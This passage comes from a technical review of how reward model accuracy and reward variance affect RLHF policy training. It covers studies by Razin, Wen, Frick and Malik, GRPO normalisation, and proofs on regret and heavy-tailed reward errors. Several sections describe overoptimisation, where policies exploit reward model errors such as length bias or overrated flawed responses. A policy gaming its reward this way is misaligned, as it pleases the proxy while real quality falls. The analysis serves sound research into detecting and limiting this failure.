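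The variances are comparable because the team first divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The reward variance is then roughly the share of all score variation that occurs between responses to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, which can't be used to improve a policy because the policy doesn't determine its prompts. Even the gold reward has a fairly low variance by this measure.

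After one epoch of training (half a pass over the prompts in the software used), reward variance correlated at 0.834 with the gain in gold reward. Off-policy accuracy correlated at −0.507 and on-policy accuracy at −0.283. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940. This fits the theory, in which variance determines how fast the reward model's score rises and accuracy determines how much of that rise is also a rise in gold reward.

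Training directly on the gold reward was also slower at first than training on some of the learned reward models. The order changed with longer training, as policies trained on the learned models stopped improving sooner and some runs ended in overoptimisation. The less accurate model's advantage is therefore limited to short training, as in the three-response example. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that developers commonly stop after a few epochs for this reason.

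### How much depends on the constructed model

The reward model that shrinks the gold reward a thousandfold on half the prompts is artificial. It proves that accuracy alone can be insufficient, but it is also one of only six data points behind the correlations. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation for variance, 0.834, just passes, and the two negative correlations for accuracy fall well short.

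Barring ties, the published rank correlations and the table together fit only one order of gold reward gains after the first epoch. The model trained with 50% on-policy pairs produced the largest gain, followed by the 75%, 100% and 25% models, then the constructed model, and last the model with no on-policy pairs. So the constructed model beat one trained model, which had almost three times the constructed model's variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy in the experiment.

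Without the constructed model, the rank correlation between on-policy accuracy and gold gain rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Reward variance has the same rank correlation with gold gain among the five trained models, because it ranks them in the same order as on-policy accuracy does. The trained models therefore can't be used to tell which of the two properties mattered. The constructed model separates the two only by being extreme in both. The rank correlation between off-policy accuracy and gold gain stays negative without the constructed model, at −0.3, though five points can't establish much.

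Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. The table gives the correlations with gold gain after one epoch, each calculated across six reward models.

| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
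| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled by within-prompt spread | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |

The correlation of 0.834 is by far the highest of the five. In the fourth row, the team rescaled the six reward models to have the same average spread within prompts during training. On-policy accuracy then predicted gold gain better than the original variance did. In the last row, the trained reward models had similar variances, so variance was little help in distinguishing them. The paper's evidence is stronger for the combined measure, which did well in four of the five settings, than for variance alone. Variance alone reliably predicted only the rise in the reward model's own score, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98.

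Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not solve the problem. It enlarges the gaps between scores, but it also enlarges the random error in a gradient estimated from a few samples. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, scaling did not change the trends. This is probably partly because they used the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size and so cancels most of any overall change of scale. The theorems describe plain gradient ascent, where a change of scale has its full effect.

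### Public reward models and different policies

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models instead of constructed ones. These models scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the RewardBench accuracy benchmark, and each was used to train six policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. ArmoRM again provided the gold reward.

The best reward model varied with the policy, as the third theorem suggests. For one Llama-3.2-1B policy, RM-Tulu-V2-8B, with a RewardBench score of 74.5, gave a gold gain of 0.320, while the top-scoring model, at 90.9, gave 0.278. For another version of Llama-3.2-1B, the top-scoring model gave the largest gain, 0.124, compared with 0.097 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B.

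High reward variance alone did not make a reward model the best one to train with. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it always raised its own score the most, but it never produced the largest gain in gold reward. Its on-policy accuracy was the lowest of the four reward models.

For four of the six policies, the winning reward model had the highest or joint highest on-policy accuracy, and for the other two it was within a percentage point of the highest. These results are strong evidence against choosing a reward model by its benchmark score, but much weaker evidence against choosing one by its accuracy on the policy's own responses.

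### Does normalising each prompt remove the problem?

GRPO can compensate for low variance by dividing each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A prompt with small gaps between scores then produces advantages as large as a prompt with large gaps. In the three-response example, a group of eight responses contains no C about 92% of the time. Models 1 and 2 then give identical advantages after normalisation, because both put B above A and the size of the gap cancels. Model 2's early lead would therefore largely disappear. The constructed reward model would also lose its disadvantage, because dividing by the standard deviation largely undoes the multiplication by 0.001.

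Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models, but not with the constructed one. For Pythia-1B, two reward models with the same on-policy accuracy of 70.0% gave gold gains of 0.131 and 0.067, so accuracy did not fully explain the gains. Variance doesn't explain the difference either, since the model with the larger gain had the lower variance. For the two Llama policies, the four reward models gave similar gains, with differences mostly within the spread between runs.

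Under GRPO, the reward model's own score still tended to rise most where variance was highest. This is weak evidence that the effect survives normalisation, because if two policies each improve by one standard deviation, the score rises by more points under the reward model with the wider spread. These runs also sampled only two responses per prompt. Normalisation then gives the higher-scoring response a fixed positive advantage and the other an equal negative one, whatever the gap between their scores. Apart from the KL penalty, the update therefore depends only on which response scored higher, and on-policy accuracy measures how often that ranking is correct.

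Normalisation works well if small gaps are as reliable as large ones. Learned reward models make errors. If those errors stay the same size while the real differences shrink, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies mostly error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise and concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In its experiment with a Bradley-Terry style reward model, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the policy's answers.

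*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, proves a lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance, so halving the variance doubles the bound, all else being equal. Low variance therefore makes GRPO's updates noisy rather than slow. If the noise comes from errors in the scores, on-policy accuracy is also low, so testing accuracy on the current policy's responses would reveal part of the problem.

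Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weights for pass/fail rewards. If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and an improvement on that prompt gets a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 4.6 when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, gives every prompt the same weight.

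Image generation may be an example of the harm. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), two widely used reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give almost the same score to different images made from one prompt. Normalisation then directs most of the training effort towards tiny, spurious differences, and scores rise while the images get worse. The paper illustrates the narrow spread of scores with sample images, which makes the explanation plausible, but it does not measure how much of the deterioration comes from this effect.

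Some developers now measure variance when they design a reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to judge answers from Qwen3-4B against rubrics. A weighted average of all the criteria had a variance of 0.10 within groups of answers to the same prompt, compared with 0.18 for completeness alone and 0.17 for accuracy alone. Averaging lowers variance whenever the criteria don't rise and fall together, because an answer's strengths on some criteria offset its weaknesses on others. Averaging can also cancel out some of the judge's errors, so the lower variance doesn't by itself make the combined score less useful for training.

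### Errors that help

The three-response example shows that it matters which responses the spread in rewards comes from, but reward variance does not measure this. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same Princeton group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ask which reward model errors slow the policy down.

Suppose the policy in the example trains on the gold reward. C's advantage is three times B's, but B is 49 times as likely, so B's logit at first rises about 16 times faster. The policy can therefore end up giving almost all its probability to B, a mediocre answer. The scores of its samples then hardly vary, and learning stalls. A reward model that wrongly gave B a low score would prevent this. Shang and colleagues prove that, for tabular-like policies with exact gradients, such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time when the best response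 starts out rare enough.

The proven speedup from the helpful error grows slowly as the best response's initial probability, p, falls. Training takes time at least of order p^(−14/13) with the correct reward and at most of order p^(−1) with the error. The guaranteed speedup is therefore of order p^(−1/13), which grows only tenfold when p falls by a factor of 10 trillion. The actual speedup may be larger, since these are bounds.

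The same stalling can occur in a real language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two rule-checked formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, giving half credit for satisfying a single constraint could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught it both. They also found cases where partial credit worked better, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward works better.

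Other errors make little difference. If a bad response should score very low but only scores low, it is still below the policy's average, so it still loses probability. Errors on responses that the policy almost never gives also have little effect. Shang and colleagues used the first observation to revise the accuracy measure, so that it does not count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt.

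They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, training with RLOO and using ArmoRM as the gold reward. It usually predicted gold gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to likely responses didn't consistently help. The choice of test data had a clearer effect. Accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 predicted the outcome markedly less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set.

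## What happens to the policy when reward model accuracy is varied

Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy can mislead by constructing a perfectly accurate reward model, but their example doesn't show how often accuracy misleads a developer choosing among ordinary reward models. Answering that requires measuring the accuracy of many reward models and optimising a policy against each. Researchers who have done this report correlations between accuracy and policy performance that range from strongly positive to negative. Much of the disagreement comes from how the reward models in each experiment differed from one another, and from whether the policy learned from their scores or only from their rankings.

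### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold standard

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, after flipping a different share of the labels for each one. They then optimised the same language model against each reward model, once with best-of-n (n = 1,280) and once with PPO without a KL penalty. To judge the results, they used each reward model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gives 90 pairings, and used no human judges.

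For every pairing, the team measured accuracy on the prompts and responses of the RewardBench benchmark and calculated this ratio:

outcome = gold gain from optimising against the tested model / gold gain from optimising against the gold model itself

If optimising against the gold model raises the gold reward by 2.0 and optimising against the tested model raises it by 1.5, the outcome is 0.75. A negative outcome means the policy got worse.

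| Relation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall rank correlation (τ) | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Kendall's τ is the easiest to interpret because, without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Roughly speaking, the more accurate of two reward models produced the better policy 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% of the time with PPO.

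The last row shows how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate reward model. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of that model's policy, and a random choice among nine would score 0.31. Under PPO, the most accurate model produced the best policy for at most four of the ten gold standards, since five first places and five last places would average 0.56, above the PPO score. Under best-of-n, the maximum is five. So even in an experiment where accuracy clearly helps, the most accurate reward model often doesn't give the best policy.

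The results also show that accuracy alone doesn't determine the outcome. If model A ranks 80% of pairs as model B does, then B ranks 80% of them as A does, so swapping the gold model and the tested model leaves the accuracy unchanged. The swap did change the outcomes, and PPO produced more extreme values than best-of-n.

The Spearman correlation of 0.610 for PPO is uncertain. An appendix reports 0.484 for what appears to be the same setting, with the same reward models and no KL penalty. The correlation rose to 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05 and was 0.627 with a penalty of 0.10. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 without a penalty to 0.375 at 0.10, so accuracy predicted the overall order of the policies better with that penalty but was less useful for identifying the best one. Each correlation is based on ten PPO policies, so differences of about 0.1 deserve little weight.

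A more serious limitation is that the ten reward models differ only in label noise. Random flips make a reward model less reliable without changing which features it rewards, whereas public reward models may also differ in how much they reward length, caution or formatting. Wen and colleagues tried other sources of variation, though only with best-of-n. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in a separate test trained ten reward models on increasing amounts of data. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well when only the amount of data varied, possibly because those reward models were so similar.

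Such a drop is what one would expect from statistics alone. Suppose accuracy and outcome have a correlation of R, and a second experiment covers a range of accuracies only u times as wide, with the same scatter around the same straight line. The correlation then becomes

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

With R = 0.75 and u = 1/3, r is 0.35. The correlation can therefore be weak among similar reward models even when it is strong among reward models of very different quality.

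### Which test pairs predict the outcome

Wen and colleagues also varied the pairs on which they measured accuracy.

With best-of-n, reward model accuracy predicted the outcome better when both were measured on the same kind of prompt. Accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, compared with only 0.24 for accuracy on code prompts. Under PPO, using the same kind of prompt no longer helped. The correlation with the maths outcome was 0.15 for accuracy on maths prompts and 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO. This is plausible because every PPO update changes the weights that the policy uses for all prompts, whereas best-of-n handles each prompt separately.

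The team also had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts. The rank correlation with PPO outcomes weakened steadily as the share grew, while the correlation with best-of-n outcomes changed less.

How well accuracy predicted the policy's performance also depended on the quality of the test responses. The researchers sorted the responses to each prompt by gold reward and built tests from different parts of the ranking. Best-of-n outcomes were easiest to predict from accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response, and PPO outcomes from accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response. PPO without a KL penalty pushes the policy hard towards responses with high gold rewards, so the reward model has to keep ranking good responses correctly.

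Using five responses per prompt instead of two, which gives ten pairs instead of one, raised the rank correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the spread of about 0.04 that the team found when it resampled the responses in the two-response tests. The clearer benefit is that this spread fell by more than half. Extra responses also require more labels. With a fixed budget of simulated noisy comparisons, they helped best-of-n at first and gave PPO no significant advantage.

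### Departures from the noise curve

In the noise model, a reward model's accuracy determines what share of any score gain is real. Wen and colleagues estimated this share under best-of-n and found that several pairings fell far from the predicted curve.

The results depended on the choice of gold model. When the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as n grew. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score eventually declined for nearly every tested model, including some with accuracies similar to those in the first case. Simple noise can't cause such a decline, so other kinds of error must be involved. The experiment doesn't identify them, but it does show that two gold models from the same data and architecture can lead to different conclusions about whether overoptimisation is happening.

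### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies did best when trained on moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

Their policies were T5 models in three sizes, all small by current standards, which wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions from the QA-Feedback dataset. Separate reward models, built on the Longformer text encoder, assessed relevance, factuality and completeness. The team varied each reward model's accuracy by changing how long it trained. They then ran PPO with these reward models and judged the policies with three other models, which they describe as independent and highly accurate.

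| Task | Training steps of the tested reward models | Accuracy of the tested reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

In every task, the judge was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model tested, though rounding could put the gap at about one point for completeness and relevance. The judge is therefore poorly suited to detecting whether the best reward model's errors harmed the policy trained with it.

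However, weak judges don't necessarily produce a false peak at moderate accuracy. If a judge's errors are random, averaging over 948 test questions cancels most of them. Under the noise model, a judge that ranks 70% of pairs correctly has a correlation of 0.59 with true quality, so a real difference between two policies would look about 40% smaller but keep its direction. Only systematic errors could reverse the difference. If the judges learned from the same labels as the tested models, shared mistakes would probably favour the longest-trained models, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found.

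A bigger problem is that the experiment varied accuracy by varying training length, which affects much more than accuracy. A reward model trained for only two steps has hardly begun to separate good answers from bad ones, so its scores may also have an unusual spread. The published settings include a single mean and standard deviation for rescaling the scores. If the experiment used these constants for every reward model, a model with a narrower spread of scores gave its policy a weaker reward relative to the KL penalty. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of accuracy.

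The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. For relevance and factuality, they measure yes-or-no classification, not the ranking of pairs. If the 64% for factuality belongs to the model with two training steps, it may reflect little more than the share of the more common label.

Chen and colleagues assessed policies at regular intervals and looked for the top performers, and their settings list only one random seed. With many reward models of intermediate accuracy and only one at the top, the best policy will usually come from an intermediate model by chance alone. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, too, the most accurate model usually failed to give the best PPO policy, although accuracy and policy performance were positively correlated. A paradox would require policies to get reliably worse, over several runs, as accuracy rises beyond some point. Readers can't check this because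 Chen and colleagues present policy performance as three-dimensional surfaces without error bars.

The proposed explanation is overfitting, but the team measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted reward model should do worse. Overfitting could still matter if the most accurate models failed on the new kinds of answers the policy wrote during training, but nobody measured their accuracy on those answers.

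The training records also do not point to a common mechanism. Compared with the most accurate model, the reward model behind the best T5-small policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness. The policy moved less from its starting point in the relevance task and more in the other two.

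For these small models on one dataset, the reward model with the highest test accuracy did not always produce the policy that an imperfect judge scored highest. This is a reason to try several reward models before choosing one, but not to make a reward model less accurate on purpose.

### Human votes on nine policies

Both experiments so far used models as judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead collected 12,190 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

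They trained nine policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different public reward model. The starting policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model scored highest became the chosen response and one of the others became the rejected response. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. They measured the reward models' accuracy against about 16,000 earlier human votes on answers from 20 other language models.

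| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |

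The starting policy scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine policies therefore ended up no better than they began, including the one trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model. The best policy gained 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means people preferred its answers to the starting policy's about 55% of the time.

Frick and colleagues tested many measures of reward model quality and found that accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores best. They report a correlation of up to 0.77, or 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest prompt categories. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

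With only nine policies and so many measures to compare, the strongest correlation will look strong partly by luck. The overall accuracies in the table correlate with the Arena scores at 0.71, but at only 0.28 without the two Athene models, so the headline result depends heavily on one family of reward models. Several of the paper's authors had also worked on Athene, though this can't have biased the votes, because the voters didn't know which model they were judging.

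A reward model can also gain accuracy on human votes by preferring longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches 59.8% of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models match. Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores slightly less well after Frick and colleagues adjusted those scores for style.

Accuracy is a suitable measure for this training method because DPO used the reward model only to pick chosen and rejected responses. As in best-of-n, the size of the gaps between the model's scores had no direct effect. Frick and colleagues caution that a reward model may need different qualities for PPO.

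### When best-of-n and PPO disagree

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, for both methods. In its benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. Stronger language models were less useful for this test because more of their 16 responses were correct, so the reward model's choice made less difference. The correlation might therefore be lower for a stronger policy.

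The team then ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks, most of which have checkable answers.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu, with Tulu's comparisons in the training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
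| From Tulu, trained only on other comparisons | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. The difference persisted when Malik and colleagues reduced the KL penalty. PPO seems to work better when the reward model and the policy share a base model, or *lineage* as they call it.

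The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends almost entirely on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 for all 17 and −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels. Neither number shows how accuracy affects PPO in general, because the positive correlation mostly reflects how much damage a terrible reward model does, and the negative one reflects the failure of the Llama-based models.

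Among the nine reward models in the first row, a benchmark score almost 19 points higher brought no visible gain after PPO. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may have evened out the differences. Still, these results suggest that once a reward model is reasonably good and suited to the policy, higher accuracy on a general benchmark may do little to improve the policy.

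The effect of lineage is large, but the evidence for it comes from only one policy and three reward models that share a single alternative base. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are also closely related, since both started from Llama 3.1 8B. The team tested only reward models with the same tokeniser as the policy, because a mismatch is awkward to implement, so we don't know how PPO would perform with a reward model from an unrelated family.

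Reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher, which may help explain the difference in PPO. Malik and colleagues found this bias by comparing how reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, but they didn't test whether it causes the difference. Under DPO, a shared lineage gave no obvious advantage. Frick and colleagues started with a Llama 3.1 policy, but got better results training it with InternLM2-7B-Reward than with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

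*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), an earlier study from an overlapping team, compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, both built from Tulu 2. The 70-billion-parameter models were best at choosing among 16 responses from a Tulu 2 policy, while a 13-billion-parameter model scored highest on RewardBench. According to Malik and colleagues, the study's reward models performed similarly well in PPO despite differing in benchmark accuracy. This matches the plateau in their own experiments, and in both cases the reward models and the policy shared a lineage.

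| Study | Who or what judged the policy | Best-of-n | Trained policy | Shared base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The other reward models in turn | Accuracy helps clearly | PPO: accuracy helps, less reliably | Yes, in the main experiment |
| Chen and colleagues | Three models, 70–78% accurate | Not tested | PPO: moderate accuracy reported as best | No |
| Frick and colleagues | People | Tested only on tasks with checkable answers | DPO: accuracy on human votes helps | Mixed |
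| Malik and colleagues | Task benchmarks | Accuracy helps strongly | PPO: plateau, and a drop for a different base | Mixed |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Task benchmarks | Larger models help | PPO: little difference | Yes |

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues built every reward model and the policy from the same base, so differences in lineage could not affect the PPO results. This may be one reason they found a positive correlation while Malik and colleagues found a plateau. Another may be that they included noisy reward models, since accuracy predicts best when some of the reward models are bad.

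### Newer benchmarks and larger reward models

Some benchmark developers still test only best-of-n. *RM-Bench* (2024), for instance, reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better answers to maths and coding problems. Given the results of Malik and colleagues, we can't treat this finding as evidence about PPO.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward models of different sizes to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a maths competition than a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while coding results differed by less than 1%. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were generally better, but the higher-scoring of two models was not always the better one. With the 7-billion-parameter reward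 model, scores rose during training largely because it encouraged longer responses, and this weakness mattered more than its benchmark score.

In *R-Align* (2026), the reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracy correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the performance of the trained policies on three benchmarks. On one of these, HelpSteer3, a score that also counted whether the model's reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947. This is plausible, because a reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as its length, may well fail once the policy starts writing differently. But the accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73% and 76%, and in such a narrow range even a useful measure would show a weak correlation. The result is therefore little help in choosing between reward models with 60% and 75% accuracy.

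*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that it predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. Its downstream evaluation uses criteria tailored to each case, so part of the advantage may come from testing the reward model on what the policy will later be evaluated on.

### Whether to use the policy's own responses

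Razin and colleagues argue that developers should measure accuracy on responses from the policy they intend to train. Wen and colleagues checked this by building separate tests from the responses of four language models, including the policy itself, and comparing how well each test predicted the outcome. They found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own responses.

| Source of the test responses | Rank correlation with best-of-n outcome | Rank correlation with PPO outcome |
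|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the worst prediction for best-of-n and the best for PPO, although their advantage over the original responses for PPO is smaller than the spread between resampled tests. The PPO results therefore slightly favour Razin and colleagues, whose experiments also used policy gradient training.

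The teams probably reached different conclusions mainly because they made their reward models differently. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse at ranking responses from any source, so tests on Vicuna's responses and on the policy's will put the ten models in nearly the same order. Razin and colleagues instead varied where the training comparisons came from, and tests on the policy's responses and on other responses put their trained reward models in almost opposite orders. Only an experiment of this kind can show that it matters whose responses are used in the test. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so they are probably more like those of Razin and colleagues.

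Pairs from a single policy are also harder to rank, because the responses are alike. The reward models' measured accuracies are then closer together, so chance affects their order more. A test on the policy's own responses therefore needs more prompts, or more responses per prompt, to be as reliable as a test on pairs with clearer differences in quality. RewardBench's original pairs have such differences, which may be why accuracy on them predicted best-of-n results so well even though the responses came from other models.

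The two teams also trained their policies differently. Razin and colleagues measured gains after one epoch with a KL penalty, when the policy still resembled its starting point. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a penalty, and reward model accuracy best predicted the outcome when it was measured on pairs containing better responses than the starting policy usually writes. Responses sampled before training stop being representative of the policy once training has changed it.

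## Whether a reward model stays accurate as the policy changes

Each training update makes the policy more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. As the policy produces more of these overrated responses, the reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons becomes a poorer guide to its accuracy on the policy's current responses.

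Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models at each of three model sizes on the same human comparisons of summaries, changing only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. At each size, accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet more than half the time, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different summaries out of the same 16. When they trained a policy against one of the models, the rank correlation between the models' scores for the policy's new summaries dropped, especially under a weak KL penalty. Models that disagree can't all be right, so the drop suggests that accuracy fell too. Part of the drop may only reflect that the trained policy's responses were more alike.

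### Low average error and high regret

Regret is the gap between the gold reward of the best possible policy and that of the trained policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error on the training data guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, a reward model can have that error on some data distributions and still produce a policy with high regret.

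A simple bound for a single prompt shows why. Let ε be the reward model's average absolute error on the data, and let D_min be the share of the rarest response. An error on one response contributes to the average in proportion to that response's share, so a rare response can have a large error without raising ε much. The response with the highest score is worse than the best response by at most the sum of the errors on the two, which gives

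regret ≤ ε / D_min

A language model can write so many different responses that D_min is close to zero, and the guarantee is then useless.

Suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's responses are decent, with a gold reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 0.1% share a flaw that makes them worthless, with a gold reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1.5. Its average error is only 0.0015, and it misranks only the 0.2% of pairs that contain one flawed and one decent response. Without a KL penalty, training ends with a policy that writes only flawed responses.

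A penalty helps only if it is strong enough. Flawed responses score 1 higher than decent ones, so the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies their odds by e^(1/β). With β at 0.1, their share rises from 0.1% to 96%. With β at 0.2, it rises only to 13%. In general, overrated responses with a small starting share p and a score lead of g make up most of the output once

g > β · log(1/p)

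A developer who knew g and p could choose β accordingly, but would then already know what was wrong with the reward model. A higher β also limits how much the policy can favour rare responses that deserve their high scores. Fluri and colleagues prove that regularised training in general can still fail in this way.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example, the reward model overrates flawed responses by a fixed amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens if a few errors are enormous. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies have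 almost the same average gold reward as the starting policy.

To build such a policy, take the responses that the reward model overrates by more than t and raise their total probability to 1/t. Leave everything else in proportion. A fraction 1/t of the responses now scores more than t too high, so the average score rises by about 1 or somewhat more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(1/t) · log(1 / (t · P(error > t)))

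The table shows the results of this construction for two error distributions, using the exact divergence. The probability of an error above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | Score gain, heavy tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Score gain, light tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
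| 10 | 10% | 1.3 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy keeps its score gain while the penalty almost vanishes, but the penalty remains when the errors are light-tailed. If the errors are independent of quality, none of these changes improves the gold reward.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found little sign of heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only text that Llama would almost never write. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35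 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million samples to reach the same divergence.

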